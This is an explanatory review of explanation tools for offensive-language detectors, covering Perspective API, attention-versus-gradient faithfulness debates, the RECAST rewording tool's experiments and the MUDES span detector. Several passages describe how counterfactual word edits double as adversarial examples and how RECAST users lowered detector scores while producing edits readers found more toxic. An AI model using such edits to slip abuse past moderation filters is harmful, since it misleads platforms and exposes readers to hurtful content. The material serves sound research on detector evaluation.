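# Explanation tools for users of offensive-language detectors, compared with error analysis for developers

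## How detectors decide, and who wants the decisions explained

An offensive-language detector is a model that scores or labels text as toxic, offensive or hateful. Publishers and social platforms use detectors because their users post more than any staff could read. Detectors make many mistakes, and two kinds of software help people deal with them. One shows users why the detector flagged a comment and what they could change about it. The other shows developers which types of comment the detector gets wrong, how often and why. Researchers tend to call both "explainability", although an explanation that helps one audience can be useless to the other.

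Here, an end user is someone who writes posts that the detector classifies, or reads posts that it lets through, and who had no part in building it. A developer is someone who trains, tests or changes the detector.

### From labelled comments to a flag

Developers train a detector on comments that annotators have marked as toxic or acceptable, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those marks as closely as possible. A well-documented example is Perspective API, a free detector from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) trained its model on 38 million labelled records, heavily skewed towards English, from comments that clients had sent to the service.

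For each comment the model returns a number p between 0 and 1, and training attaches a penalty to every guess. If y is the annotators' label (1 for toxic, 0 for acceptable), the penalty is:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A toxic comment that scores 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the model's total error, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. The training program repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to lower that total. No one gives the model a definition of an insult, so it learns whichever patterns of characters occurred with the label "toxic", including accidental ones.

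The labels themselves are opinions. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 people each rated 20 comments from a pool of 107,620 posted on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and they disagreed about what counts as toxic.

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a post. Coral, a comment system for news organisations, has a default threshold of 0.8. When a comment scores higher, its author can revise it. If the new version still scores too high, Coral holds it back and sends it to a moderator, who sees the score.

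Suppose a site receives 1,000 comments in a day, 100 of them offensive. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags 80 of the offensive comments and 40 acceptable ones. The 40 acceptable comments it flags are false positives, and the 20 offensive comments it misses are false negatives. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might cut the false positives to 5 but increase the false negatives to 45. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores perfectly separate offensive comments from acceptable ones, which they don't.

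The developer can report that the detector wrongly flags 40 of 900 acceptable comments, or 4.4%, which sounds tolerable. But those 40 are among only 120 flagged comments, so a person whose comment has just been flagged faces a one-in-three chance that the flag is wrong.

Papers differ on what a detector should catch. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity by its effect on a conversation, as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive someone away. Offensive language is defined by the words themselves. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets for African languages, counts swearing, name-calling and profanity as offensive. *CrowdCounter* (2024), a dataset of replies to abusive posts, counts only language that insults a particular person or group, which would exclude swearing at the weather.

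Hate speech attacks people, or encourages violence against them, because of race, religion, gender or a similar characteristic. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats it as a subset of offensive language. That works for most examples, but a polite paragraph arguing that [IDENTITY] people should lose the vote contains no rude words, and a detector that has learned to flag rudeness may well miss it. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five points on which definitions of hate speech vary, including which groups count as targets, whether dominance matters, and what consequences the speech might have. They want developers to settle these points according to the task, which seems right, because until then nobody can say whether a given flag is a false positive.

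### Explaining a single decision

Someone might write "You idiot, that was a brilliant goal" under a video of a friend's match. If the detector scores the comment 0.86 and the threshold is 0.8, the system hides the comment and puts it in a queue. (All scores for this comment are fictional.) A single-decision explanation is an account of why the detector gave this one text its score.

The usual form of explanation is word attribution, a number for each word that estimates how much it contributed to the score. The most direct method is to delete a word and score the comment again. Without "idiot" the score drops to 0.10, so "idiot" gets an attribution of 0.76. Without "brilliant" it rises to 0.91, so "brilliant" gets −0.05 because it was lowering the score. Deletion can mislead when words have overlapping effects. If the comment contained two insults, removing either one might leave the score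 high, and both would get low attributions. Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging a word's effect over every combination of the other words. A 30-word comment has more than a billion combinations, so in practice these values are approximated.

Gradient methods don't require deleting words. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the score would change if those numbers shifted very slightly. This takes one extra pass through the network, whereas deletion takes one rescoring per word. However, no English word has numbers almost identical to those for "idiot", so the gradient describes a change that no writer could make. Attention weights take even less computation. Many language models already compute, for each word, how heavily to draw on every other word, and a tool can display those weights as shading.

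A counterfactual edit is a change to a text made to see whether the detector's output changes. For example, replacing "idiot" with "genius" lowers the score to 0.05. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, give the general method, which is to find the text c nearest to a text x for which the detector's output f(c) differs from f(x). The result depends on how distance is measured. If it is measured by the number of characters changed, the nearest acceptable version of the comment may be a misspelt "idi0t", which is no politer. Bhatt and colleagues point out that the same formula produces adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. They describe a company whose quality-assurance team ranks the words of a post by gradient and alters the top ones until the label flips, to test how easily its model breaks. The same edits therefore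 help honest authors, developers looking for weaknesses, and abusers trying to evade the detector.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. For example, a highlight on "idiot" would convince nearly anyone, even if the detector had actually reacted to the opening "You". In that case, an author who removed "idiot" would find the comment flagged again.

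Researchers can check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed, by testing it against the model. In an erasure test, they remove the words that supposedly matter most and check that the decision changes, or remove the ones that supposedly matter least and check that it doesn't. Asking people whether an explanation seems right can't establish faithfulness, because they don't know what the model computed. Showing that people perform better with the explanation can't establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't show which words the model relied on. Attention weights have a mixed record on faithfulness, and several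 studies cast doubt on them. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, so they call for measures of how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

Large language models add a new version of the problem because they can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours plausible explanations over accurate ones.

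### Two questions about one comment

The person who wrote the football comment wants to know why the detector flagged it and what to do now. The second question is about recourse, meaning something an affected person can do to change a decision, such as rewording or appealing. Platforms often answer neither question. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, draws on earlier research in which users did not always get an adequate explanation for a removal. Highlighting "idiot" and suggesting a replacement would be a real improvement on no explanation, but it would be slightly misleading. It would make the flag look justified, when the comment was friendly and the proper remedy for the mistake is an appeal.

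One comment hardly matters to a developer, who wants to know how many friendly insults the detector wrongly flags and why. Answering this takes error analysis, the study of when, how often and why a model fails across many texts. The developer might collect 200 affectionate insults between friends and find that the detector flags 130 of them, an error rate of 65%, compared with 4.4% for acceptable comments in general. A set of texts like this, with a stated property on which someone measures the error rate, is called an error group. The errors could arise because annotators saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, or because friendly insults were rare in the training data, and each cause needs a different remedy. The developer could not identify the cause from 200 explanations that all point to the word "idiot".

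Bhatt and colleagues found this difficulty at a company that detects drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers used heatmaps, the image version of word attribution, to see why the model detected smiles that weren't there. This worked on tiny datasets, but the engineers could not combine the heatmaps from 100 million frames into anything informative. Words are easier to count than pixels, so the problem may be milder for text, but a count of suspicious words still doesn't show how often the detector is wrong.

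Moderators decide whether a flagged post breaks a platform's rules, which is a narrower question than whether the post is offensive. Like a post's author, they look at one post at a time, but they have many to review. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) surveyed people who moderate Reddit communities, and many described working through reported items one by one until they had cleared the backlog. Anything a tool shows moderators therefore has to be quick to read. One organisation interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues highlights the word that counted most towards flagging a malicious review, so that a hired moderator can see it at a glance.

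Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that explanations of individual predictions went mostly to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models before release. Hardly any reached the people affected by the decisions. Interviewees said this was because the explanations often clashed with domain experts' judgement, some took too long to compute, and some risked leaking private data. The sample leaned towards members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the interviews are more than seven years old. Still, *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, repeats the finding as current, along with another group's warning that data scientists often over-trust and misuse explanation tools.

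Later work complicates the division by job. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to sorting people into "experts" and "end users" and inferring their needs from those labels. They separately describe what people know and what they are trying to do, such as debugging a model, justifying an action or contesting a decision. On this view, debugging is also a task for people who live with a system's errors, since they are often better placed than developers to spot them. A lawyer or activist may want to contest decisions that did not affect them personally. This correction is fair, and it applies to offensive language because someone who uses a dialect every day knows things about it that a developer elsewhere does not. The two questions are still distinct, however. An end user who tries to show that a detector treats a whole dialect unfairly is asking the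 developer's question and needs the developer's kind of evidence.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of about 2,000 papers, makes a similar distinction. It separates local explanations, which concern one input, from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour in general. Word attributions are local, test suites are global, and counterfactuals can be either. The survey also found that people outside language-technology research care less about a model's internal parts and favour popular attribution packages, probably because the software is easy to use, so the packages' popularity is weak evidence of what anyone needs. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) ties the difference to purpose, since developers need technical faithfulness and detail, while people subject to a decision need an explanation accessible enough to act on.

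Rewording an explanation can adapt it to different audiences, but it cannot turn evidence about one comment into a count over thousands. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) presents a system that takes a fixed set of attributions for a medical prediction and rewords it for each audience. For patients, it puts the factors they can do something about first, even when other factors contributed more to the prediction. A tool for flagged comments could similarly start with the words an author can easily replace.

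There is little evidence that explanations help people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested an explanation on people. They searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so they surely missed some studies. Even if they missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be 7%.

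### Perspective API

Much of the research on explaining detectors is based on Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia. A client sends a comment and a list of attributes to score, such as toxicity, insult or threat, and gets back a number for each, with no explanation. In the sample request in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, the comment scores 0.9 out of 1.0 for toxicity.

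Perspective API was free, fast and eventually available in 18 languages. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. They also found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other models, 61 to grade the output of language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training text for language models. The other 18 were critiques.

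Sources disagree about what a Perspective score means. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 predicts that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues deny that the score tracks either agreement among people or severity. They report that Jigsaw normalised it on a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. If 0.8 means an 80% chance that a comment in that collection is toxic, the same evidence gives a chance of about 31% on a site where one comment in ten is toxic. Researchers nevertheless turned scores into yes-or-no labels at cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting the cut-off.

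The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model periodically. It did not announce every update, and clients could not call an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by rescoring a public dataset whose scores dated from 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the changes were clear improvements. The opening of a sentence about arthropods went from 0.84 to 0.11, and one about an Indonesian football club went from 0.87 to 0.01. But rescoring also reordered a widely used ranking of 37 language models, moving one unchanged OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. Explanations can become outdated for the same reason, since advice to an author about which word to replace holds only for the version of the detector that produced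 it.

Perspective has other well-documented faults. It over-flagged sentences that merely named an identity, along with African-American English and slurs that communities have reclaimed. It missed hatred that relies on background knowledge, and it labelled replies to hate speech as hateful. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that one harmless sentence scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. Hartmann and colleagues note that, when compared with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, Perspective reached an F1 of at most 0.33 at any threshold. F1 combines missed and mistaken flags, and a perfect score is 1. They concede that Jigsaw published far more about its model than its competitors did, which makes its faults easier to see, and that Perspective still outperformed academic hate speech models in real-world tests.

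Outside researchers could measure these disparities but not trace their causes. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they worked, so nobody outside the company can establish whether dialect is over-flagged because of the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's end date. The company stopped accepting new users after February and offers no help with migration, citing lower demand for a standalone tool. The obvious substitutes also have problems. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is offered under a single "latest" label, and the underlying model can also change without notice.

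Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to keep studying its errors on those texts. The archive can't support tools that let a person edit a comment and watch the score change, because each edit makes a new text and Perspective will not be available to score it after December.

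## RECAST: flagged words and suggested rewordings for authors

RECAST is a web tool in which people can edit a comment, watch a detector's score change as they type, and replace the words that seem to have raised it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Mailchimp, an email-marketing company, built it for people who write comments and know nothing about machine learning. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool and two experiments with it. People who used the tool got more of their edits past the detector, but other people tended to find those edits more toxic than edits made without the tool. This suggests that explaining a detector to the people who write comments may not improve what they write.

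### A survey and five goals

Wright and colleagues began with a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The 100 respondents were Americans with Reddit and Twitter accounts. Sixty-two noticed toxic language online often or always, and 43 felt that it harmed their lives offline. Asked an open question about moderation and free speech, 36 strongly favoured moderation and 31 were very sceptical of it.

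Among respondents who had had a post removed, 52% said they often or always received feedback when a person removed it, compared with 36% when an automated system did. When asked what tool they would like, respondents described something similar to a spellchecker, "like auto correct but for language vs. typos", with a way to appeal and to report mistakes. Many were hostile to any such tool because they feared censorship. The sample was small, two-thirds male and three-quarters white, so the percentages are weak evidence about internet users in general, but the answers were specific enough to guide a design.

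The team drew five goals from them. Explanations should teach users how the detector behaves in general, as well as why it flagged a particular comment. The author should make every change, so the tool should not rewrite whole comments automatically. The display should be simple enough for people who rarely read charts or whose English is limited. Reporting a mistake should be easy. The tool should run on an ordinary computer, and its code should be open to everyone. Teaching general behaviour is the most ambitious goal, because the author sees only one comment at a time.

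### One comment through the interface

RECAST needs attention weights from inside the detector, but Perspective API returned only scores. Wright and colleagues therefore trained a substitute detector based on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using a public collection of 312,735 Wikipedia discussion comments from a Jigsaw competition. Given a random toxic comment and a random acceptable one, their detector scores the toxic one higher about 98% of the time, close to the winning entry's result in the competition.

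One test comment is "Would you both shut up, you don't run wikipedia, especially a stupid kid." The imagined author is an experienced Wikipedia editor who has lost patience with two newcomers. When the author enters the comment, a bar at the top shows the detector's probability that the comment is toxic, as a percentage from 0 to 100. The bar moves with each edit.

RECAST underlines every word, with a darker line where the detector's attention is heavier. "Kid" has a visible underline even though it isn't an insult, because, in the team's interpretation, being rude to a child adds to the toxic context. Words with useful replacements also have a yellow highlight. Hovering over one opens a list of replacements, as in a spellchecker, and choosing one updates the bar. Selecting part of the comment shows the score for that part alone, so the author can see whether "shut up" or "a stupid kid" is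 the bigger problem. RECAST can also suggest replacements for a whole phrase, which helps with "shut up", since neither word is rude by itself.

RECAST highlights a word only if it meets three conditions:

1. The word's attention weight is above 0.2.
2. At least one possible replacement scores below 0.4 when the detector sees it alone.
3. Putting that replacement into the comment lowers the score of the whole comment.

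RECAST finds possible replacements in two ways. First, it looks up the word's 10 nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words close together if people use them in similar contexts. For "stupid", the neighbours might include "silly" and "dumb". Second, it hides the word and has a BERT language model predict the missing word. It keeps the 20 most likely predictions, which fit the grammar but can ignore the meaning. For example, "little" and "good" both fit the gap in "especially a ___ kid", but they mean different things. RECAST then combines the two lists and uses only the detector's scores to judge politeness, removing any word that scores 0.4 or more alone or fails to lower the comment's score.

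### The price of a live display

Wright and colleagues considered two ways of finding the words that matter, attention and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients refine the ordinary gradient method. They start from a blank input, b, and move in small steps to the real text, x, averaging the gradient on the way. For each number i in the representation of a word:

attribution of i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i between b and x

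Here f is the detector's score, and a word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its numbers. The attributions for the whole comment sum to f(x) − f(b), the entire difference between the comment's score and the blank's. The drawback is that each step needs its own pass through the network.

Attention needs no extra passes. BERT puts a special marker at the start of each text, which collects information from all the words for the final decision. RECAST takes the attention from this marker to each word in the last layer, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units. On the team's desktop computer, this took 99 milliseconds, compared with 1,880 for integrated gradients. The team chose attention because an author can't experiment comfortably when every change means waiting nearly two seconds.

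Newer measurements also show a large difference in speed. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) processed 19.23 texts a second with raw attention and 0.197 with integrated gradients.

The team also checked whether attention picks sensible words. If X and Y are the sets of words that two methods flag in a comment, their measure of agreement is:

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

Over 7,979 comments, the average overlap between attention and integrated gradients was 0.82. On 50 comments in which people had marked the toxic words, attention scored 0.87 and integrated gradients 0.86.

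Dividing by the smaller set makes those numbers look better than they are. If a person marks "shut", "up", "stupid" and "kid" in the Wikipedia comment and attention flags only "stupid", the overlap is 1/1, a perfect score, although attention missed three of the four words. A method that flagged all 13 words would also get a perfect score, 4/4. F1, which penalises both missing and surplus words, would be 0.4 in the first case and 0.47 in the second.

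In addition, the paper's authors marked the 50 comments themselves. They knew what the tool was meant to do, and they chose its thresholds to make the highlights match human annotation as closely as possible. A fairer test would have used outside annotators and comments that were not used to set the thresholds.

Mihaila's comparison is closer to that. It used posts from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset in which annotators marked the words that justified their labels. Against those marks, attention reached an F1 of 0.362 and integrated gradients 0.345. These scores aren't directly comparable with RECAST's overlaps because the data and the measure differ. But here too, the slower method, integrated gradients, matched people's choices no better than the fast one. Mihaila also trained a small network to turn attention patterns into human-like highlights. It reached 0.473 at 13.9 texts a second,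 which would be quick enough for a live tool.

However, Mihaila left out acceptable posts and posts that the detector had misclassified. The results therefore don't cover wrongly flagged comments, and the people who wrote them arguably need an explanation most. Agreement with human highlights also measures only plausibility.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued for years about whether attention shows what a model relied on. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models on tasks such as classifying film reviews and ranked the words in each text by attention. They compared this ranking with rankings by gradient and by how much the prediction changed when they removed each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ was about 0.44 between attention and gradients,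 and about 0.34 between attention and word removal.

Jain and Wallace also replaced a model's attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". They found very different weights that emphasised "was" and left the model's output at 0.01, which is strongly negative. They argued that a highlight on "waste" can't explain the answer if the model would have reached the same answer while attending to "was".

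Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights along with everything else, so weights invented separately for each review may be ones that no trained model would produce. They added that attention might offer one explanation of a prediction, but not the only possible one.

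To make the test fairer, they trained new models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The training program minimised this quantity for each text:

TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_old) − λ KL(α_new ‖ α_old)

TVD is the difference between the two models' predictions ŷ, KL is the difference between their attention weights α, and λ sets how strongly training rewards a difference in attention. Such models exist, which supports Jain and Wallace, but their attention usually differed less from the original than the invented weights had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original attention therefore carried useful information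 about which words mattered. They concluded that attention may serve as a plausible explanation, but that anyone who wants the one faithful account of a decision should hesitate to rely on it.

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes how Serrano and Smith removed words to see how a model's output changed. Words with the highest attention usually influenced the output more than words with the lowest, but they often had to remove many highly weighted words before the model changed its decision. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they also found that combining attention with gradients predicted a word's importance better than attention alone.

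It isn't clear how much of this applies to RECAST. The 2019 experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and have a single attention layer, while BERT has many. By BERT's last layer, the numbers at the position of "kid" also contain information from "stupid" and the rest of the sentence, so attention to that position is partly attention to those other words. Jain and Wallace's results suggest that this mixing matters, because the agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.67 in models that represented each word without its context.

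"Attention is not Explanation" reports that rearranging a model's attention often barely changed its predictions, but there was an exception. When a model had to recognise diabetes in hospital notes, rearranging its attention did change its positive predictions, and the paper suggests that a few telltale words decided those cases. Explicit insults may work in the same way. If so, attention would be more trustworthy for a comment full of swearing than for a politely phrased attack.

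Studies of detectors give little support to attention-based explanations, but they don't show that gradients are reliable either. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, found that both produced inconsistent explanations, and considered their value for detecting hate speech questionable. Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024), in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*, combined word removal with a user study. The best method was LIME, which alters a text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Integrated gradients came second, followed by a method that combines attention with other parts of the network. However, LIME processed only 0.120 texts a second in Mihaila's tests, or more than eight seconds per text.

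*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested language models that were told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the models were most likely to use the word, it received an average attention of 0.011 when they used it and 0.012 when they did not. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal and warns against treating it as a direct measure of what information a model uses.

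Attention also has no sign, so in the comment "You idiot, that was a brilliant goal", a dark underline beneath "brilliant" could mean that the word raised the score or lowered it. An author who took every dark underline as a criticism might delete "brilliant", even though it is the friendliest word in the comment.

*Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone worries about the faithfulness of attention when other measures of importance already exist. RECAST uses attention because it is fast. The tool partly guards against misleading attention by rescoring the comment with each replacement, so a yellow highlight means that at least one replacement lowers this detector's score. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a related check on a model for legal cases, deleting the sentences with the highest attention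 to see whether the prediction changes.

The underlines have no such check. The attention threshold can also exclude an important word before RECAST tries any replacements for it. In an earlier short paper, also called *RECAST*, Wright, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) replaced "idiotic" with "nonsensical" in a comment that also contained "moron". The score fell, but "moron" then received less attention than the word "video", so the underlines would have directed an author to the wrong word.

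Deleting each word in turn and rescoring the comment might have caught this. For the 13-word Wikipedia comment, this would take 13 rescorings, while RECAST already tests up to 30 replacements for one highlighted word. Deletion can also give misleading results when insults overlap, and Wright and colleagues compared attention only with integrated gradients, not with deletion. A tool could reasonably use attention to draw the first underlines and deletion to correct them a moment later.

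### What the 50 editors learned

For their first experiment, Wright and colleagues recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person edited four comments in a plain text editor, watched a video about RECAST, and then edited four different comments with the tool. The comments came from a pool of nine. Five were Wikipedia comments, for which the team invented a context, and four were replies that Twitter had hidden behind a warning about offensive content.

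Afterwards, 78% of participants agreed that RECAST was easy to use, 70% that it helped to reduce toxicity, and 80% that it helped them understand how the detector labels comments. The margins of error are 11 to 13 points. Most participants had just used the tool for the first time in a paid task, and people tend to be polite when they rate a tool in that setting. Wright and colleagues recognised this problem and added an open question about what makes the detector label language as toxic.

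The answers are more persuasive than the ratings. Several participants noticed that the detector reacted to individual words more than to the meaning of a comment, and some thought it treated slang unfairly. One participant compared two sentences. An affectionate one containing a swear word, about a friend the writer would take a bullet for, scored 100%, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2%. The participant had found a real weakness without any technical training, although two sentences can't show how often the detector makes such mistakes.

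It is harder to say what the other 49 learned, because nobody tested their understanding directly by asking them to predict how the detector would score a new comment. Böck and colleagues did show participants a text with highlighted words and ask them to guess the model's output, but they used only five texts, all of which the model had classified correctly. Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026), in *User-Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code-Mixed Hindi–English*, also had people predict a classifier's behaviour and answer "what if" questions about it. RECAST's study had no such test, so its 80% measures how well people felt they understood the detector.

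### Lower scores and more hurtful comments

In the second experiment, 1,458 people each saw an original comment, one edit someone had made with RECAST and one made without it, and weren't told which edit was which. They rated the toxicity of all three versions and how well each edit kept the original meaning. Three people judged each set.

The detector still flagged 2.4% of the edits made with RECAST, compared with 9.9% of those made in the plain editor. Raters found that both kinds of edit preserved the original meaning 60% of the time, so RECAST users did not get lower scores simply by changing the subject. However, the raters were more likely to call an edit toxic if its author had used RECAST. Judged by the raters' labels, RECAST was least successful when the original comment was most toxic.

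The gap between 9.9% and 2.4% is probably real, though the paper overstates its precision. The margins of error, 2.6 and 1.4 points, are about right for nearly 500 independent edits in each condition. But 50 people making four edits each produced only about 200, and many of these must have appeared in more than one comparison. With 200 edits, the margins would be roughly 4 and 2 points, which still leaves a clear gap. The paper also reports rank correlations between the toxicity of the originals and the edits, but these are best ignored because one has an impossible p-value, greater than 1.

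Without help, people got about nine in ten of their edits past the detector. RECAST helped them get most of the rest past it too, but the comments came across somewhat worse to readers.

Wright and colleagues explain this with a familiar saying: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A detector's score is useful because comments with low scores are usually less hurtful. Once people choose words to lower the score, a low score becomes a weaker sign that a comment is less hurtful.

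The design of the suggestions makes the problem worse. Write the detector's score for a candidate wording c as:

s(c) = h(c) + e(c)

Here h(c) is how hurtful people find the wording and e(c) is the detector's error. The author sees the score s, but wants h to be low. If the candidates are near-synonyms, they are about equally hurtful, so their scores differ mostly because of the detector's errors. Choosing the lowest score then mostly means choosing the word whose hurtfulness the detector underestimates most.

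As a made-up example, suppose people would rate "dumb" at 0.7 and "dim-witted" at 0.8 in the Wikipedia comment, while the detector gives them 0.9 and 0.2 because "dim-witted" was rare in its training data. RECAST would suggest replacing "dumb" with "dim-witted", which would make the comment slightly nastier but greatly improve its score. The team warns on the project's code page, *An Interactive System to Understand End-User Recourse and Interpretability of Toxicity Detection* (2021), that RECAST sometimes recommends replacements that people consider toxic but its detector does not.

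Someone working in the plain editor has no score to aim for and must imagine how a reader would react. They may decide that the problem is the comment's contempt for the newcomers, and rewrite it as a request to discuss the changes. A RECAST user can replace "stupid", watch the score bar fall and stop there. This seems a likely explanation of the results, but the experiment can't confirm it because RECAST introduced the score, the underlines and the replacements together. A third group with only the score bar would have helped show which of them caused the harm.

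The order of the tasks is a more serious flaw. Everyone used the plain editor first and RECAST second. By the fifth comment, some participants may have been bored and made less effort, which would make the RECAST edits seem worse to readers. Others may have improved with practice, which would have the opposite effect. The team could have solved this by having half the participants start with RECAST, but it only randomised the comments between the two halves. The detector's results are less vulnerable because RECAST filters its suggestions by the same score that the detector reports, but fatigue could have affected the human ratings.

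Participants also edited comments that other people had written. Wright and colleagues reasonably chose this design so that they could compare many edits of the same text. But the paid participants had no quarrel with the two Wikipedia newcomers and little attachment to the original wording. The real author may still be angry, and might ignore the suggestions or accept the smallest change that gets the comment published. The study can't show which is more common, and it was too short to show whether people would keep using the tool.

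RECAST, like any tool that helps people lower a detector's score, could help someone get abuse past a filter. Wright and colleagues reply that bad actors already do this by trial and error, and that honest users can't challenge a system they don't understand.

Some of the nine comments arguably needed no editing. In one, a Liverpool supporter calls another fan "mate" and dismisses their opinion of two goalkeepers as "rubbish". The team describes this as typical British English that Twitter's filter hid as potentially offensive. In the second experiment, raters judged the original comments not to be toxic in a significant minority of cases. Lowering the score of a comment like the football fan's isn't a useful improvement, because the author has only learned to write in a way that the detector accepts.

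The 2020 paper raises the same issue with dialect, using a sentence that is harmless in African-American English but received a fairly high score from RECAST's detector. The tool can usefully show the author this mistake, but it can also encourage the author to give up the dialect. A platform that saw only the revised comment would never find out that its detector had been wrong.

### Carrying complaints to developers

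RECAST lets users report wrong flags to the developers through a text box below the comment. On a real platform, these reports would go to the company running the detector. Wright and colleagues hope that developers would use the reports to retrain the model, and that users could use them to put pressure on platforms with biased detectors.

The form is a good idea and fits what the survey respondents asked for. Someone who has seen the underlines can complain that the detector reacted to "mate", which is more useful to a developer than a complaint that the site is unfair. The author's explanation of what the comment meant could be more useful still, since the underlines may be wrong. But neither experiment tested whether people would fill in the form, whether developers could use what they wrote, or whether anything would change afterwards.

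Even if many people used the form, developers would get a biased sample of errors. People complain when a detector wrongly flags their comments, but they have little reason to report an insult of theirs that it missed, and the target of that insult isn't using RECAST. Complaints also don't reveal the error rate. If 40 people write in about British slang, the developer knows that the detector sometimes gets slang wrong, but the 40 could be 2% of all acceptable comments containing slang or 60% of them. Measuring the rate would take error analysis, for which Wright and colleagues mention Errudite, a tool for testing a suspicion about a model's errors on an entire dataset.

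## ToxiShield and MUDES: explanations from a separate model

RECAST takes its underlines from inside the detector it explains. Other tools get the explanation from a second model, which works with any detector, even a closed one like Perspective API, and can write whole sentences instead of shading words. However, the second model receives only the comment and perhaps the flag, so it can describe what might be wrong with the comment but not what made the detector flag it.

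### Colouring the words that people would mark

In *MUDES*, Ranasinghe and Zampieri (2021) describe a system that finds the offensive words in a text. They trained it on data from a public competition. The organisers had three crowdworkers mark the offensive passages, or spans, in each of 10,000 online comments. The model learned from these marks to label every word or word fragment as offensive or not. Anyone can paste a text into the MUDES web page and see the offensive words in red, without programming.

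The competition scored systems by comparing characters. If S is the set of characters that the model marks and G is the set that people marked:

precision P = |S ∩ G| / |S|, recall R = |S ∩ G| / |G|, F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose people marked "idiot" in "You idiot, that was a brilliant goal" and the model coloured "You idiot". Recall would be 1, precision would be 5/9 because people marked five of the nine coloured characters, and F1 would be 0.71. The best English version of MUDES had an average F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.34 for a simple list of swear words.

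These spans predict which words crowdworkers would mark, so they are not evidence of why another detector flagged the comment. MUDES would probably colour "idiot" in the football comment even if the site's detector had not flagged the comment.

Some offensive comments also get no colour. The annotators marked nothing in one of the paper's training examples, which calls a family "silver spoon parasites", but they marked "silly" in "You're just silly". A person who wrote a comment like the first could receive a flag with no explanation.

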